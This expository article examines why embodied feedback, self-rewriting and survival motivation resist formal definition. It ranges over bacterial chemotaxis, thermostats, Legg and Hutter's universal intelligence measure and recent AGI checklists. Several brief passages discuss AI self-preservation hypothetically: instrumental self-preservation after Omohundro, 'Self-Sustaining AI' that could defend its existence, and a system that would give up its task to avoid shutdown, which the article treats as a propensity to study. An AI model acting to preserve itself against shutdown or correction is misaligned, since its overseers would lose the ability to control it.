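# Defining intelligence: why embodied feedback, self-rewriting and the drive to survive are hard to describe formally

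## What it takes to describe a faculty formally

Experts disagree about what intelligence is. Many of their definitions list faculties, the capacities something needs to count as intelligent. Three of these are especially hard to express in mathematics or code. Embodied feedback is the loop in which a system's movements change what it senses next, in a way that depends on the physical properties of its body. In self-rewriting, a system changes the rules, code or structure by which it operates. Survival motivation is a system's tendency to act to preserve its own existence, whether a designer built it in, the system learned it, or it follows from some other goal.

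A formal description of a faculty states it in mathematics or code, precisely enough that two people would apply it in the same way. Equations already exist for each of the three faculties, and in some cases so does working software. Whether any of these count as formal descriptions depends on what the description is for.

### Three example systems

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella. Turning them one way moves the cell in a fairly straight line, called a "run", and turning them the other way makes it tumble and point in a more or less random direction. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, an undisturbed run lasts about one second on average and a tumble about a tenth of a second. A cell swimming towards more sugar takes longer to tumble, so its runs in that direction last longer and it drifts up the gradient.

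A swimming bacterium is a simple example of embodied feedback. In *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) contrast a cell stuck to a microscope slide, which receives whatever signal the experimenter supplies, with a free cell, whose own path determines the signal. The cell's body also matters because it is so small that random collisions with water molecules turn it by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds, which limits how long any run can keep its direction. In their simulations of steep gradients, feedback could trap a cell in a state where it stopped navigating, unless its motor also adapted.

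It is less clear whether the cell rewrites itself. Its receptors reset their own sensitivity over roughly 1 to 30 seconds, so the cell responds to changes in concentration over a wide range of background levels. This changes a setting, but whether it also changes a rule depends on where one draws the line between the two.

Swimming helps a bacterium to survive, but researchers disagree about whether how well it is surviving affects how it swims. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food and ignores others that it consumes readily, which suggests that the cell responds to its receptors and not to its needs. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) collects later evidence against this view. Glycerol, for instance, did not attract the cells in Adler's experiments but did in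 later ones, and for several substances the attraction seems to depend on the cell's metabolism.

A thermostat, a much simpler case, switches a heater on when the room is colder than a set temperature and off when it is warmer. This changes the temperature it measures next, so it has a kind of feedback. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which scores systems against a list of conditions for being an agent, gives the thermostat partial credit for feedback but fails it overall because it uses its set temperature only for comparison with the room's. The thermostat also doesn't rewrite itself, and it shows no sign of survival motivation, since in a burning house it would only switch the heater off.

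The third example is a language-model agent that runs code and reads the result. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce further text. Programmers turn it into an agent by adding code, often called a scaffold, that runs the commands the model writes and returns the output to it. The output of one command affects what the model writes next, so the agent gets feedback, though it has no body in the ordinary sense.

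Of the three systems, the *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) has the best claim to self-rewriting. It begins with a single coding agent. An agent changes its own code to produce a new agent, which the system then scores on a coding benchmark. Agents can't edit the outer process that selects which agents to build on. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists reported gains from 20% to 50% for the Darwin Gödel Machine on part of SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults to repair, and from 17% to 53% on a different part for a similar system called SICA. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another system, Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

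*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) mentions self-preservation among the goals that a capable artificial agent may adopt as a means to other goals, an idea from a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro. An agent might adopt this goal because it cannot finish its task if it no longer exists. This argument is about what such agents might do and does not establish that any particular agent has the motive.

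### The agent and environment loop

Most mathematical work on intelligent behaviour divides a situation into two parts, an agent that chooses actions and an environment that responds to them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give a standard version. The two parts take turns. The environment sends an observation *o* and a reward *r*, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action *a*. This produces a history:

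o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ a₃ …

The agent's policy, written π, is the rule by which it picks its next action from the history so far. For example, π(a₂ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) is the probability that the agent's second action is a₂, given everything that has happened up to that point. The environment, written μ, is a rule of the same kind that gives the probability of the next observation and reward. The agent's aim is to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

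V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

Here E is the average over all the ways the interaction might go. Legg and Hutter require that the total never exceed 1, so that the sum stays finite.

Their worked example is a game with two 50-cent coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The action is the guess (0, 1 or 2), the observation is how the coins land, and the reward is one dollar or nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and zero and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess 1, which earns 50 cents a round on average. If the coins might be biased, a better policy is to count the heads and change the guess if they come up much more or less than half the time.

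The thermostat fits the same scheme. Its actions are "on" and "off", and one could give it the perceptions that Legg and Hutter use as an illustration: cold with reward 0, warm with reward 1, and hot with reward 0.3. A real thermostat receives no reward, so the person who builds the model has to add it. Choosing a reward for the bacterium is difficult because it could be sugar at the receptors, sugar digested or time spent alive, and one of these can increase without the others.

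Feedback means that a system's output affects its later input. The loop has feedback because μ depends on past actions. The thermostat's feedback is negative, which means that it pushes the temperature back when it strays from the set point. Engineers already used this structure. Legg and Hutter point out that the loop is, under different names, the controller and "plant" of control theory, where the plant is the machine or process under control.

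They also stress that the framework "only describes their roles" and leaves open how the agent and the environment work inside. This makes it very general. Since π can depend on the whole history, it covers any amount of learning. But an agent that rewrote its own rule at step 50 would appear in the mathematics as one fixed rule that behaves differently before and after step 50. The framework also has no symbol for the agent's body and no action that destroys π. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) criticises the scheme on related grounds, since it presumes an agent with a clearly defined goal, whose actions affect the environment only within limits set beforehand.

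### Computability and Kolmogorov complexity

Something is computable if a fixed step-by-step procedure can work it out and always finishes. Multiplication is computable. The best-known uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual argument in a short paragraph. Suppose that some procedure H always answers the question correctly. Then write a program q that takes the text of any program p and asks H whether p would stop if it received its own text as input. If H answers yes, q goes into an endless loop; if H answers no, q stops at once. Now run q on its own text. It stops exactly if it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. (Textbooks often credit this to Alan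 Turing's paper of 1936. Hamkins and Nenu find neither the problem nor this argument there, although Turing did prove that a closely related problem is undecidable. The argument appears in a book by Stephen Kleene from 1952.)

The proof rules out a single procedure that determines for every program whether it halts, but programmers regularly prove that particular programs halt.

Kolmogorov complexity, written K, measures how simple a string of symbols is by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a trillion zeros ("print 0 a trillion times"). A string of a trillion coin tosses, written as zeros and ones, is equally long, but almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter than one containing the whole string, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter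 than itself. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant, because a program can include a translator from one language to another.

K is exactly defined but not computable. Running every program, shortest first, until one prints the string can fail because some programs never stop, and no general procedure can identify which. No other method can work either, because if a program of a million bits could calculate K, a slightly longer one could search for a string whose K is above two million and print it. That string would have a program of little more than a million bits, which contradicts its K. However, any file compressor that shortens a string gives an upper limit on its K, equal to the compressed length plus the length of the decompressor.

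### Four things to ask of a formal description

Someone who asks for a formal description of a faculty might want a measure that ranks systems by how much of it they have, a model with fixed variables and rules from which they can work out what a system will do, a procedure that runs, or a test that picks out which physical things have the faculty. Having one of these does not mean being close to having the others, as the thermostat shows.

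Suppose that the faculty is the pursuit of a goal, here a room at 20 degrees. A measure is easy: count the minutes in a winter that the room spends within one degree of 20. This ranks any two thermostats, and it also ranks a tenant who gets up to work the switch by hand, without any account of how either of them does it. A model is easy too. If T is the room temperature and T_out the temperature outdoors, then

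dT/dt = −k(T − T_out) + h·u

where k is the rate at which heat leaks away, h is the strength of the heater, and u is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. The procedure takes one line of code: if T is below 20, set u to 1, otherwise to 0.

None of this settles whether the thermostat pursues a goal. Kenton and colleagues propose a causal test, under which agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on in the cold, so it fails the test. But the designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the wiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Similarly, a trained policy that has stopped learning generally fails on its own but passes when considered together with its training.

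Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, instead use behaviour alone to calculate the probability that a system is an agent optimising some function rather than a device that turns inputs into outputs. Kenton and colleagues object that this method could classify a rock as an agent if the rock happened to be the perfect size to block a pipe. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) also argues against relying on behaviour alone, partly because circumstances can prevent a system from doing what it is capable of.

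Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, doubt that there is a single answer to whether a system is an agent. They consider four conditions for agency: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. Each depends on a prior choice by the observer. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that goal. A rule such as "on when cold" is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if adaptation requires more than a fixed response to each input. Their argument is philosophical, and they say that a formal proof is still to come. If they are right, a test for agency is still possible, but anyone reporting its result has to state the choices behind it, and two people who made the same choices could still reach the same verdict.

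The formal descriptions of the other faculties have different gaps. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence is exact, but it uses K, which is uncomputable, and AIXI, the ideal agent that scores highest on it, is uncomputable too. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore calls the measure only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Self-rewriting agents can be run, but the benchmark measures how well they repair software, not how well they rewrite themselves. The *Darwin Godel Machine* paper defends this by arguing that self-improvement is itself a coding task. That is reasonable, but an agent could get better at fixing other people's software without getting better at choosing which of its own parts to change.

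Bacterial swimming has been measured and modelled well. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, report that the information a cell acquires limits how fast it can climb a gradient, and that *E. coli* comes close to that limit. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, also models survival, simulating a cell with two quantities, its food and the products of its metabolism. The cell is dead if the products run out or build up too far. It is viable if it will last on its current food supply, and precarious if it will die unless that supply changes. Egbert compares four ways of behaving by the range of starting conditions each survives, and finds that responding to both food and metabolism survives the widest range. The model gives exact consequences for survival, but only once someone has decided what counts as dead, and Egbert chose those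 limits himself. He added death by overfeeding because otherwise "grow as fast as possible" would have been the best strategy, and he notes that such deaths may be rare or absent in modern bacteria.

### Three reasons why a description may be missing

A faculty may lack a formal description because nobody has finished the work of writing one. Egbert and colleagues noted in 2010 that every available simulation of bacterial navigation left out the influence of metabolism on moment-to-moment behaviour. They built one that included it, using a single self-sustaining chemical reaction whose product makes tumbling more likely, so that the simulated cell stays where its metabolism is running well and moves on where it is not. They did this without any new kind of mathematics, by dropping the assumption that metabolism could be left out and writing the equations.

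Another possibility is that the framework leaves the faculty out. If π is a fixed rule outside the environment μ, further work with π and μ will not represent an action that damages π. That requires a different framework, and it can be hard to know in advance whether a new one would do better or leave out something else.

The last possibility is that the description cannot exist, as with a program that computes K. A proof can establish this, but only for the exact requirement it covers. The undecidability of the halting problem rules out a procedure that correctly decides, for every program, whether it halts. It does not by itself rule out checking one particular change to one particular program, which is a much weaker requirement.

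## Attempts to list the characteristics of intelligence

Anyone who wants to describe intelligence formally first has to decide which faculties belong to it. Psychologists, and later AI researchers, have mostly done this by listing them. Embodied feedback, self-rewriting and survival motivation appear on only some of these lists, and a few compilers left them out on purpose.

### Lists by psychologists

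In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published a symposium on what intelligence is and how to measure it. According to an EBSCO reference article, fourteen leading investigators took part, and most of them equated intelligence with one or more specific abilities. Lewis Terman chose abstract thinking. Some limited their definitions to knowledge and thought, while others included qualities such as perseverance. Sternberg and Kaufman's *Human Abilities* identifies two themes in the answers, the ability to learn and the ability to adapt to the environment.

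Thurstone gave one of the more detailed answers in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*. He listed three components of intelligence: the ability to hold back an instinctive response, the ability to rework it by trying out alternatives in imagination, and the will to carry out the reworked response. Holding back and reworking a response might count as a modest kind of self-rewriting, since the person changes an existing rule of behaviour.

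Another contributor, Thorndike, doubted that a sharp definition was worth the effort. He thought that people sorting human behaviour into intellect, character, skill and so on would agree in perhaps ninety per cent of cases, but would seldom agree on an absolute boundary. He advised against spending much time separating intelligence from such things as persistence or interest in mental activity.

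Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the 1921 symposium in 1986 with *What Is Intelligence?*, a book of short essays by two dozen experts. Sternberg (1986) explains that each expert answered the original questions about the nature of intelligence, its measurement and the future of research. One aim was to see how views had changed.

In December 1994 the *Wall Street Journal* printed "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a statement that the educational psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted and 52 experts signed. It defended *The Bell Curve*, by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, including the claim that average IQ differences between racial groups may be partly genetic, which mainstream science now regards as discredited. The statement defines intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending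 complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. The definition doesn't mention a body or a motive, but it includes the words "among other things", so the signatories did not claim that the list was complete.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some 70 definitions from reference works, expert groups, psychologists and AI researchers, and found three recurring features. Intelligence is a property of an individual agent interacting with an environment, it concerns the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these into their own definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

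A list of the features most definitions share tends to leave out the three faculties, which mostly appear in a minority of definitions. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* of 2006 allows for adapting "by making a change in oneself", and the AI researcher Peter Voss requires a system that can improve its own cognitive ability. The psychologist Anne Anastasi refers to abilities needed for survival and advancement in a culture, and the AI researcher Kevin Warwick to the ability to sustain successful life. Both treat intelligence as a means of staying alive, which is different from a drive to survive, since a person could have every ability Anastasi had in mind and be indifferent to survival.

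One definition in the collection, by the British psychologist Cyril Burt, excludes motives. Burt called intelligence a quality that is "intellectual and not emotional or moral", and in measuring it he tried to rule out the effects of a child's zeal, interest and industry. This makes sense for a school test, where a bored child may be as able as a keen one. But a test built on Burt's principle could not detect survival motivation, even if that motivation is important.

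### What a mathematical framework would need

A very different list came from three authors with a mathematical aim. Gaveau, Rockland and Mitter (1994), in *Autonomy and adaptiveness*, a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ask what a mathematical framework for "adaptive autonomous systems" must accommodate. Their main examples are living organisms, from *E. coli* to human beings. The project grew out of research on the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has about three hundred neurons and shows what they call a rudimentary intelligence. Their requirements are roughly these:

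- The system stays adapted to its environment, and since the environment changes, it may have to change how it relates to it.
- It works with limited time, energy and space. Most models forget this, they remark, because a formal automaton needs neither food nor fuel.
- It has its own goals, which emerge from its dealings with the environment instead of coming from a designer. The minimal goal is to maintain itself as a system, which includes keeping its metabolism within safe bounds.
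- It has some "basic circuitry" that is sensitive to changes in its internal state and can restore that state to a baseline.
- It has values, which bias it towards actions that have turned out well. Both the values and the circuitry change during its lifetime.
- It does not, in general, optimise any one quantity.
- It keeps its many subsystems working together coherently, although they may compete for the same resources.

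All three faculties are here, and maintaining itself is the goal from which the system's other goals develop. By contrast, learning by association, planning and abstraction, which resemble items in the 1994 statement, may be only secondary features that help to implement or enhance the basic ones. (The authors offer this as one of several possible views.)

The list also conflicts with the standard agent and environment loop, in which the agent tries to maximise a total reward. Gaveau and colleagues see no reason to think that an organism has a single reward function. An environment offers various possibilities, and taking one often rules out another, so the organism's problem is more like deciding which game to play than playing a given game well. They do not think that a weighted average of several goals would solve this either. If they are right, writing down a reward for a bacterium is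 hard because the bacterium may have no single reward function, not just because we don't know which number to choose.

They argue that the usual models, such as the machine, the computer and the dynamical system (a set of quantities that change over time by fixed rules), cannot capture the essential features of autonomous systems. They expect to need new kinds of mathematics but do not supply them. They call their treatment "pre-technical" and say their borrowed vocabulary points to notions that are still ill defined.

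### Recent lists for AI

The more recent lists are mostly meant to define or measure artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. The paper bases its measure on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed CHC largely through factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. If people who are good at one kind of puzzle are usually good at several others, psychologists infer that the puzzles draw on a common ability.

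Hendrycks and colleagues adapted CHC into ten domains and gave each a weight of 10%. They scored two of OpenAI's language models as follows:

| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
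| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., March 2026) lists ten faculties, chosen from research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing outputs such as speech or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The taxonomy covers what a system can do, not how it does it. Shane Legg, who helped reduce 70 definitions of intelligence to one sentence in 2007, is a co-author.

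One proposal is to test systems on tasks their developers have not seen, and to give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each of ten faculties, a system's result is the percentage of people it outperforms. The results are presented as a profile, with no overall score.

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, has the most explicit rules for what goes on the list. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, looked for "structural constraints", properties that a general intelligence would need to have, in AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Science fiction supplied further ideas but did not count as evidence. Each candidate had to pass four tests:

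1. Any general intelligence would need the property, not just a human one.
2. The property does not follow from another item on the list.
3. It operates at a level of description that no other item covers.
4. At least two independent empirical or theoretical traditions support it.

The list of candidate characteristics shrank from 30 to 23, mostly through mergers. Those remaining include symbol grounding (a link between symbols and the things they stand for), causal reasoning, curiosity, continuity of identity, intrinsic goal formation and embodiment. Only six of the 23 have been fully examined, and Bakshi treats the other 17 as provisional.

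### Which faculties appear

The table compares the lists on four points. It separates environmental feedback from embodiment because a system can learn from the results of its actions without having a body. It leaves out the 1921 and 1986 symposia because each produced many separate answers.

| List | Embodiment | Environmental feedback | Self-modification | Survival motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
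| 1994 statement | Absent | Only as learning from experience | Absent, apart from learning | Absent |
| Legg and Hutter's common features | Absent | Included, as interaction | Only as adaptation | Absent; any goal will do |
| Gaveau and colleagues | Included | Included | Included; circuitry and values change | Included as the minimal goal |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Left out on purpose | One narrow task | Recursive AI is a separate category | Self-Sustaining AI is a separate category |
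| Burnell and colleagues | Partial: motor control, but little on touch | Included, as learning from consequences | Partial: control of one's own strategies | Absent; tendencies are outside the taxonomy |
| Bakshi | Included | Included within embodiment | Not named; error correction is closest | Not named; intrinsic goal formation is closest |

The clearest deliberate omission is in *A Definition of AGI*. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors" (actuators are parts that produce movement). The theory they draw on did not require this. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that they drop six physical or sensory abilities from a list of 16 broad abilities by Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory and is also one of their co-authors. McGrew's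 list includes smell, touch and bodily movement.

Their reason is good if the body only carries signals to and from the mind, but anyone who thinks the body contributes to intelligence itself will reject the division. The division is also hard to maintain within the test, because the speed domain still includes reaction time and moving a computer mouse accurately.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory and makes the opposite choice. It averages a system's scores for quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning, and counts the average for half of the total. The other half is a single score for sensory and motor ability:

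G = 0.5 × (average reasoning score) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score)

A system with perfect reasoning scores and no sensory or motor ability would therefore get 0.5 out of 1. Under *A Definition of AGI*, its lack of movement and touch would barely lower its score. The difference comes from whether each scheme counts the missing abilities as part of intelligence, not from what the system can do.

The other two categories in *A Definition of AGI* are close to self-rewriting and survival motivation but don't quite match them. Recursive AI could carry out all of AI research and development by itself and so create much more advanced systems, but it could do so by building a successor without changing its own code. Self-Sustaining AI could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, but being able to survive does not imply any tendency to use that ability. Hendrycks and colleagues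 keep both categories separate from AGI because such systems could arrive before or after it.

Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system tends to do from what it can do. They call these tendencies "propensities", such as the willingness to take risks, and want researchers to measure them separately from the taxonomy. The drive to survive would presumably be a propensity too.

### Problems with defining intelligence by a list

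None of these lists has a rule for deciding when it is complete. Gaveau and colleagues ask whether they have omitted anything essential and give three answers without choosing between them: undoubtedly yes; the question makes no sense, because no minimum set of components is common to all such systems; and perhaps not, because every example they can think of has the features they listed. *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence* similarly argues that no empirical test could show psychologists that a given set of mental processes was the basic one.

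Bakshi's four tests apply only to characteristics that somebody has already proposed. Readers can reconstruct all thirty candidates from the published list of mergers, and neither self-rewriting nor survival motivation is among them by name. The tests were never applied to these two, so it is unknown whether they would have passed.

The items also overlap. Burnell and colleagues admit that working memory draws on memory, attention and sometimes reasoning, and that learning and memory may be difficult to separate in a test. Any score that adds up overlapping items can count one weakness several times. In *A Definition of AGI*, a model that handles images badly loses marks for visual processing, and also for working memory and speed, because some tests in those domains use images. Yet the ten domains are weighted equally, as if they were separate abilities.

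Adding up the scores can also hide a serious gap. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that gets 90% for speed and 0% for long-term memory storage. The speed result adds nine points to the total, but Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the simple average for related reasons. The choice of formula can greatly change the total. Multiplying the ten domain scores, for example, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero, because each scored zero for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the ten results alongside the total, since a system with 90% overall could still have a kind of amnesia.

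Another difficulty is that most of the lists describe one species. Bakshi accepts that human intelligence is the only known example of general intelligence and uses the first test, necessity, to separate what any general intelligence needs from what humans happen to have. But applying that test requires a prior idea of general intelligence. Bakshi's working definition, based largely on Legg and Hutter's, is the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain given enough time and information. The list therefore depends on a definition that did not come from listing characteristics. Bakshi also concedes that the case for necessity is weaker for embodiment than for symbol grounding or causal reasoning.

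Lists based on CHC have a more specific version of this problem, because factor analysis works from differences between people and can't detect anything that everyone has to the same degree. It also finds only what the tests measure. Everyone who takes an intelligence test has a living body that needs food and rest, and standard tests don't measure how well people keep themselves alive. CHC could therefore omit embodiment and survival even if human thinking depends heavily on them. Gaveau and colleagues, who started from worms and bacteria, put self-maintenance near the top.

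The items on these lists often need defining as much as intelligence does. Herbert Woodrow's definition in Legg and Hutter's collection, "the capacity to acquire capacity", is an extreme case. Bakshi's entry for embodiment contrasts "disembodied" with "constraint-grounded" cognition, but two readers could disagree about which describes a language model that controls a robot. Edwin Boring avoided the problem in 1923 by defining intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Sternberg and Kaufman call this definition empty and circular. Terman (1921), in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, had already warned against defining intelligence solely as the ability to pass the tests of a given scale.

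### What can be said for lists

A list can still be useful if its items can be tested. The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 show where GPT-5 had improved and where it had not, and Hendrycks and colleagues could identify memory storage as perhaps the most significant bottleneck. A single number would not have shown this. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that psychologists settled the structure of CHC before the argument about AGI began, so nobody can drop an inconvenient domain after seeing a system's results without openly revising the definition. The tests and weights were chosen later, however, and the paper calls for the people who chose them to disclose their choices.

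Testing can also show that two items should be one. Bakshi would count it against the list if, within a year, scores for symbol grounding and causal reasoning correlated above 0.7 across at least ten families of leading models. (A correlation of 1 would mean that both scores ranked the models in the same order.) Embodiment would look less independent of formal reasoning if one new model made comparable gains on simulated robot tasks and on mathematics and logic tests, without special training for either. These tests give the list definite ways to be wrong, which the 1994 statement lacks. They are better at showing whether two items are independent than whether either is necessary, because two abilities can improve separately even if intelligence requires only one of them.

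Thorndike's remark about the ninety per cent also supports a modest use of lists. People can study something with a vague boundary if they agree on most of the cases. Burnell and colleagues treat their taxonomy in this way, calling it a starting point that they expect to revise. They note that AI systems already have abilities with no human counterpart, such as perceiving through LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. Gaveau and colleagues say that in the fourteenth century it would have been just as hard to guess which mathematics, if any, could describe a falling body.

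Revision can help more with some of the three faculties than with others. Embodiment is the easiest to add, as the formula with a sensorimotor half shows, although that formula scores what a body can do and omits how the body shapes what the system senses next. Self-rewriting is harder to compare with human ability. People can change their habits and learn new methods, but they cannot edit a copy of their own brain, so there is no human score to compare with that of a program that edits its own code.

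Survival motivation does not fit a list of abilities because it is a propensity. A stronger tendency to preserve oneself is not obviously an improvement, as a better memory is, and a system that would sacrifice its task to avoid being switched off is not more intelligent for that reason. Researchers could measure the tendency by observing what a system does when its continued existence conflicts with another goal, but they would still have to decide whether intelligence requires it.

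## The view that intelligence is success across many environments

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, rather than as a list of abilities. How a system achieves those goals doesn't matter to them, so a clever algorithm and an impossibly large table of stored answers count equally if they perform equally well. Some people want the definition to include consciousness, creativity or emotion. Legg and Hutter reply that a broad enough measure already counts any such quality that measurably affects performance in some environment, and that a quality with no such effect is irrelevant to their goal of building powerful and flexible machines.

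On this view, a body, the ability to change oneself and the urge to stay alive are likewise means to an end. They will appear in successful systems wherever they help, so the definition doesn't need to include them. Legg and Hutter also see a problem with measuring success by survival or number of offspring, because by that measure bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

### The universal intelligence measure

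Legg and Hutter's measure is a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the intelligence of the policy π. Σ_μ is the sum over every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the sum.

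The weights have to differ because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights could not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter choose them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. Simpler environments get more weight, and each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, since a bit has two possible values.

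Complexity is different from difficulty. An environment could have an intricate structure and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent did. It would be easy, but it would get a low weight because describing it takes a long program.

A toy case shows how the sum works. Suppose that only three environments exist and that an agent can move up or down in each. In "Up", the kth move earns 2^(−k) if it is up, so the possible rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In "Change", the kth move earns 2^(−k) if it differs from the move before. In "Slide", moving up from the bottom climbs a playground slide and earns nothing, the next move slides back down and earns 2^(−k) whichever move it is, and staying at the bottom earns only 2^(−k−4). (Change and Slide are Legg and Hutter's own examples. The complexities below are invented.)

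| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Reward for always moving up | Reward for alternating, up first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Change | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Slide | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.260 | 0.240 |

In Up, the alternating policy earns reward only on odd moves, for a total of 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. Across the three environments it collects more reward than the other policy (1.5 against 1.33), but it scores lower because it does worse in the environment with the shortest description.

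Legg and Hutter use the formula to rank some real and imaginary agents, by argument rather than calculation. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores very low, because chess takes a long program to describe and Deep Blue fails in much simpler games. A basic learner does better than either. It keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation, follows the table 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. A memory of two steps lets it succeed in Change. In Slide, planning two steps ahead lets it give up the small reward for resting and climb instead.

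### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The best policy for the toy case starts by moving up. If that earns 1/2, the environment must be Up, and the agent keeps moving up. If it earns nothing, the agent alternates from then on, which is the best it can do in both Change and Slide. This policy earns the most possible in every environment and scores 0.323.

AIXI does the same with all computable environments. It starts by giving each one the probability 2^(−K(μ)). After every observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers that of the others. It then considers every action and everything that might follow, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI gets the maximum score because the measure averages reward over the same environments with the same weights.

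This scheme usefully puts everything from a random agent to AIXI on a single scale. An IQ score compares a person with other people, which is little help if machines differ in performance by many orders of magnitude. The measure is defined without reference to human abilities, particular senses or a list of required abilities. It is also precise enough for critics to prove theorems about it, as Legg and Hutter wanted.

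Some critics have argued that universal intelligence is impossible because of the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem gives every problem equal weight, while their measure does not. Their defence therefore depends on Occam's razor, which not everyone accepts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in decision-making but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the formula.

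### The argument that reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) uses reward to explain where intelligence comes from. Its hypothesis is that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward by an agent in its environment. For example, a squirrel rewarded for being less hungry has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places and mislead other squirrels about them if it is to do well. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would likewise need perception, memory and motor control, and might need language to predict a future mess from a conversation.

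Silver and colleagues expect abilities such as recognising objects to appear without a separate reward for each, because an agent in a complicated world can't do well without them. This is a stronger claim than that a suitable reward can produce any behaviour, since a designer could get a machine to recognise objects by rewarding it for each correct answer. Their claim would also explain why an animal has an ability (it tells crocodiles from logs so as not to be eaten) and how its abilities come to work together.

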